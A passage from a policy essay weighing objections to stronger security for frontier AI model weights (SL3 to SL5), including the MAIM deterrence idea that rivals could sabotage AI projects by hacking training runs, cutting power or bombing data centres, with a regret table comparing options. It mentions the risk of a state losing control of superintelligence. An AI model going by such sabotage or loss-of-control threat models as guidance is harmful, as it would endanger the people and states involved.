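which cancels the whole advantage. It would take a smaller increase still to cancel the advantage over SL4. But if avoiding theft reduced the chance of catastrophe by the same amount, the case for the programme would be twice as strong. People who agree on every other number could reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about this one.

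The practical answer is to set separate conditions for security and safety. Amodei's outline for a federal law includes risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Under such a law, a company with excellent security could still fail to meet the other conditions. Someone who doubts that a government would ever enact those other conditions has a serious reason to hesitate over a crash programme. They have less reason to oppose SL3 or SL4, because a company would struggle to argue that stopping criminals and ordinary espionage makes it safe to build superintelligence.

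### "Rivals need to be able to sabotage each other"

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

1. A country that builds superintelligence first could dominate its rivals, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone.
2. The rivals would rather sabotage the project than let either happen.
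3. They are able to do so, by hacking the training run, cutting off the power or, as a last resort, bombing the data centre.
4. Because every country knows this, none of them makes a determined attempt to get there first.

SL5 could undermine the third step. If China could no longer see into American projects or quietly interfere with them, it might assume the worst about them. It would then have to choose between accepting American dominance and using a cruder form of attack. Bauschard asks how China would respond if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. It might attack data centres.

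The most dangerous time might be while the United States is still building the protection. Shielded buildings and armed guards are hard to hide, so China would see that its chance to interfere was running out and would have more reason to act while it still could.

Preventing theft leaves many kinds of sabotage possible. Egress limits and passwords, for example, don't stop a missile strike or an attack on a power line. But Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 to protect the integrity and availability of models as well as their secrecy, so the full standard would, by design, make quiet sabotage harder.

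Theft also works badly as a deterrent, because it doesn't slow the rival's project as sabotage does, and it lets the thief continue the same work. Even strong believers in deterrence should therefore want to prevent theft, if possible without making data centres immune to attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves want states to protect the weights of the most advanced models from terrorists and other rogue actors.

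The deterrence may not hold. AI projects in another country are harder to count than missile silos, and a state may mistake an ordinary training run for an attempt at superintelligence. A hidden project might also finish before anyone noticed it. Inspections would let each side see more of the other's AI projects without relying on espionage, although the least intrusive methods aren't ready yet.

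The objection doesn't justify leaving criminals or rogue groups a way in, so it doesn't defeat the case for SL3 or for much of SL4. But it is a strong argument against building SL5 in secret. The United States could reduce the danger by telling China what it is building and why, and by offering a way to check how the sites will be used. Someone confident that the threat of sabotage keeps the peace might reject SL5 altogether, even if it cost nothing.

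### When several objections are partly right

States may defeat much of the protection, and open-weight models may also make theft less harmful. Suppose both are true, so the stronger options achieve only half of the expected reduction in theft and each theft does half as much harm. The chance of theft is then 50 per cent near SL3, 35 per cent at SL4 and 27.5 per cent after the crash programme.

| | Commercial loss | Lost race | Broken pause | Largest regret |
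|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near SL3 | 2.5 | 25 | 50 | 10 |
| Reach SL4 | 6.8 | 22.5 | 40 | 4.3 |
| Crash programme for SL5 | 21.4 | 33.8 | 47.5 | 18.9 |

SL4 dominates the crash programme and still has the smallest regret, but it now saves the racer only 2.5 compared with staying near SL3. If SL4 cost 8 instead of 5, the racer would prefer to stay near SL3, and only the supporter of a pause would still want to pay for SL4.

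Two of the objections could defeat the general case outright. The first, that protection is futile, would do so if protection hardly worked at all, but the evidence for that is poor. The second, that protection could license faster development, would do so for someone who thought the effect was large enough. Nobody has measured that effect, so the disagreement about it will probably last.

The other three objections mostly change which measures a developer should choose. Open-weight models make a very expensive programme harder to justify, worries about power are a reason for outside oversight, and the deterrence argument is a reason to be open with rivals about SL5. All five objections apply most strongly to the crash programme, and they give a developer still below SL3 very little reason to stay there.
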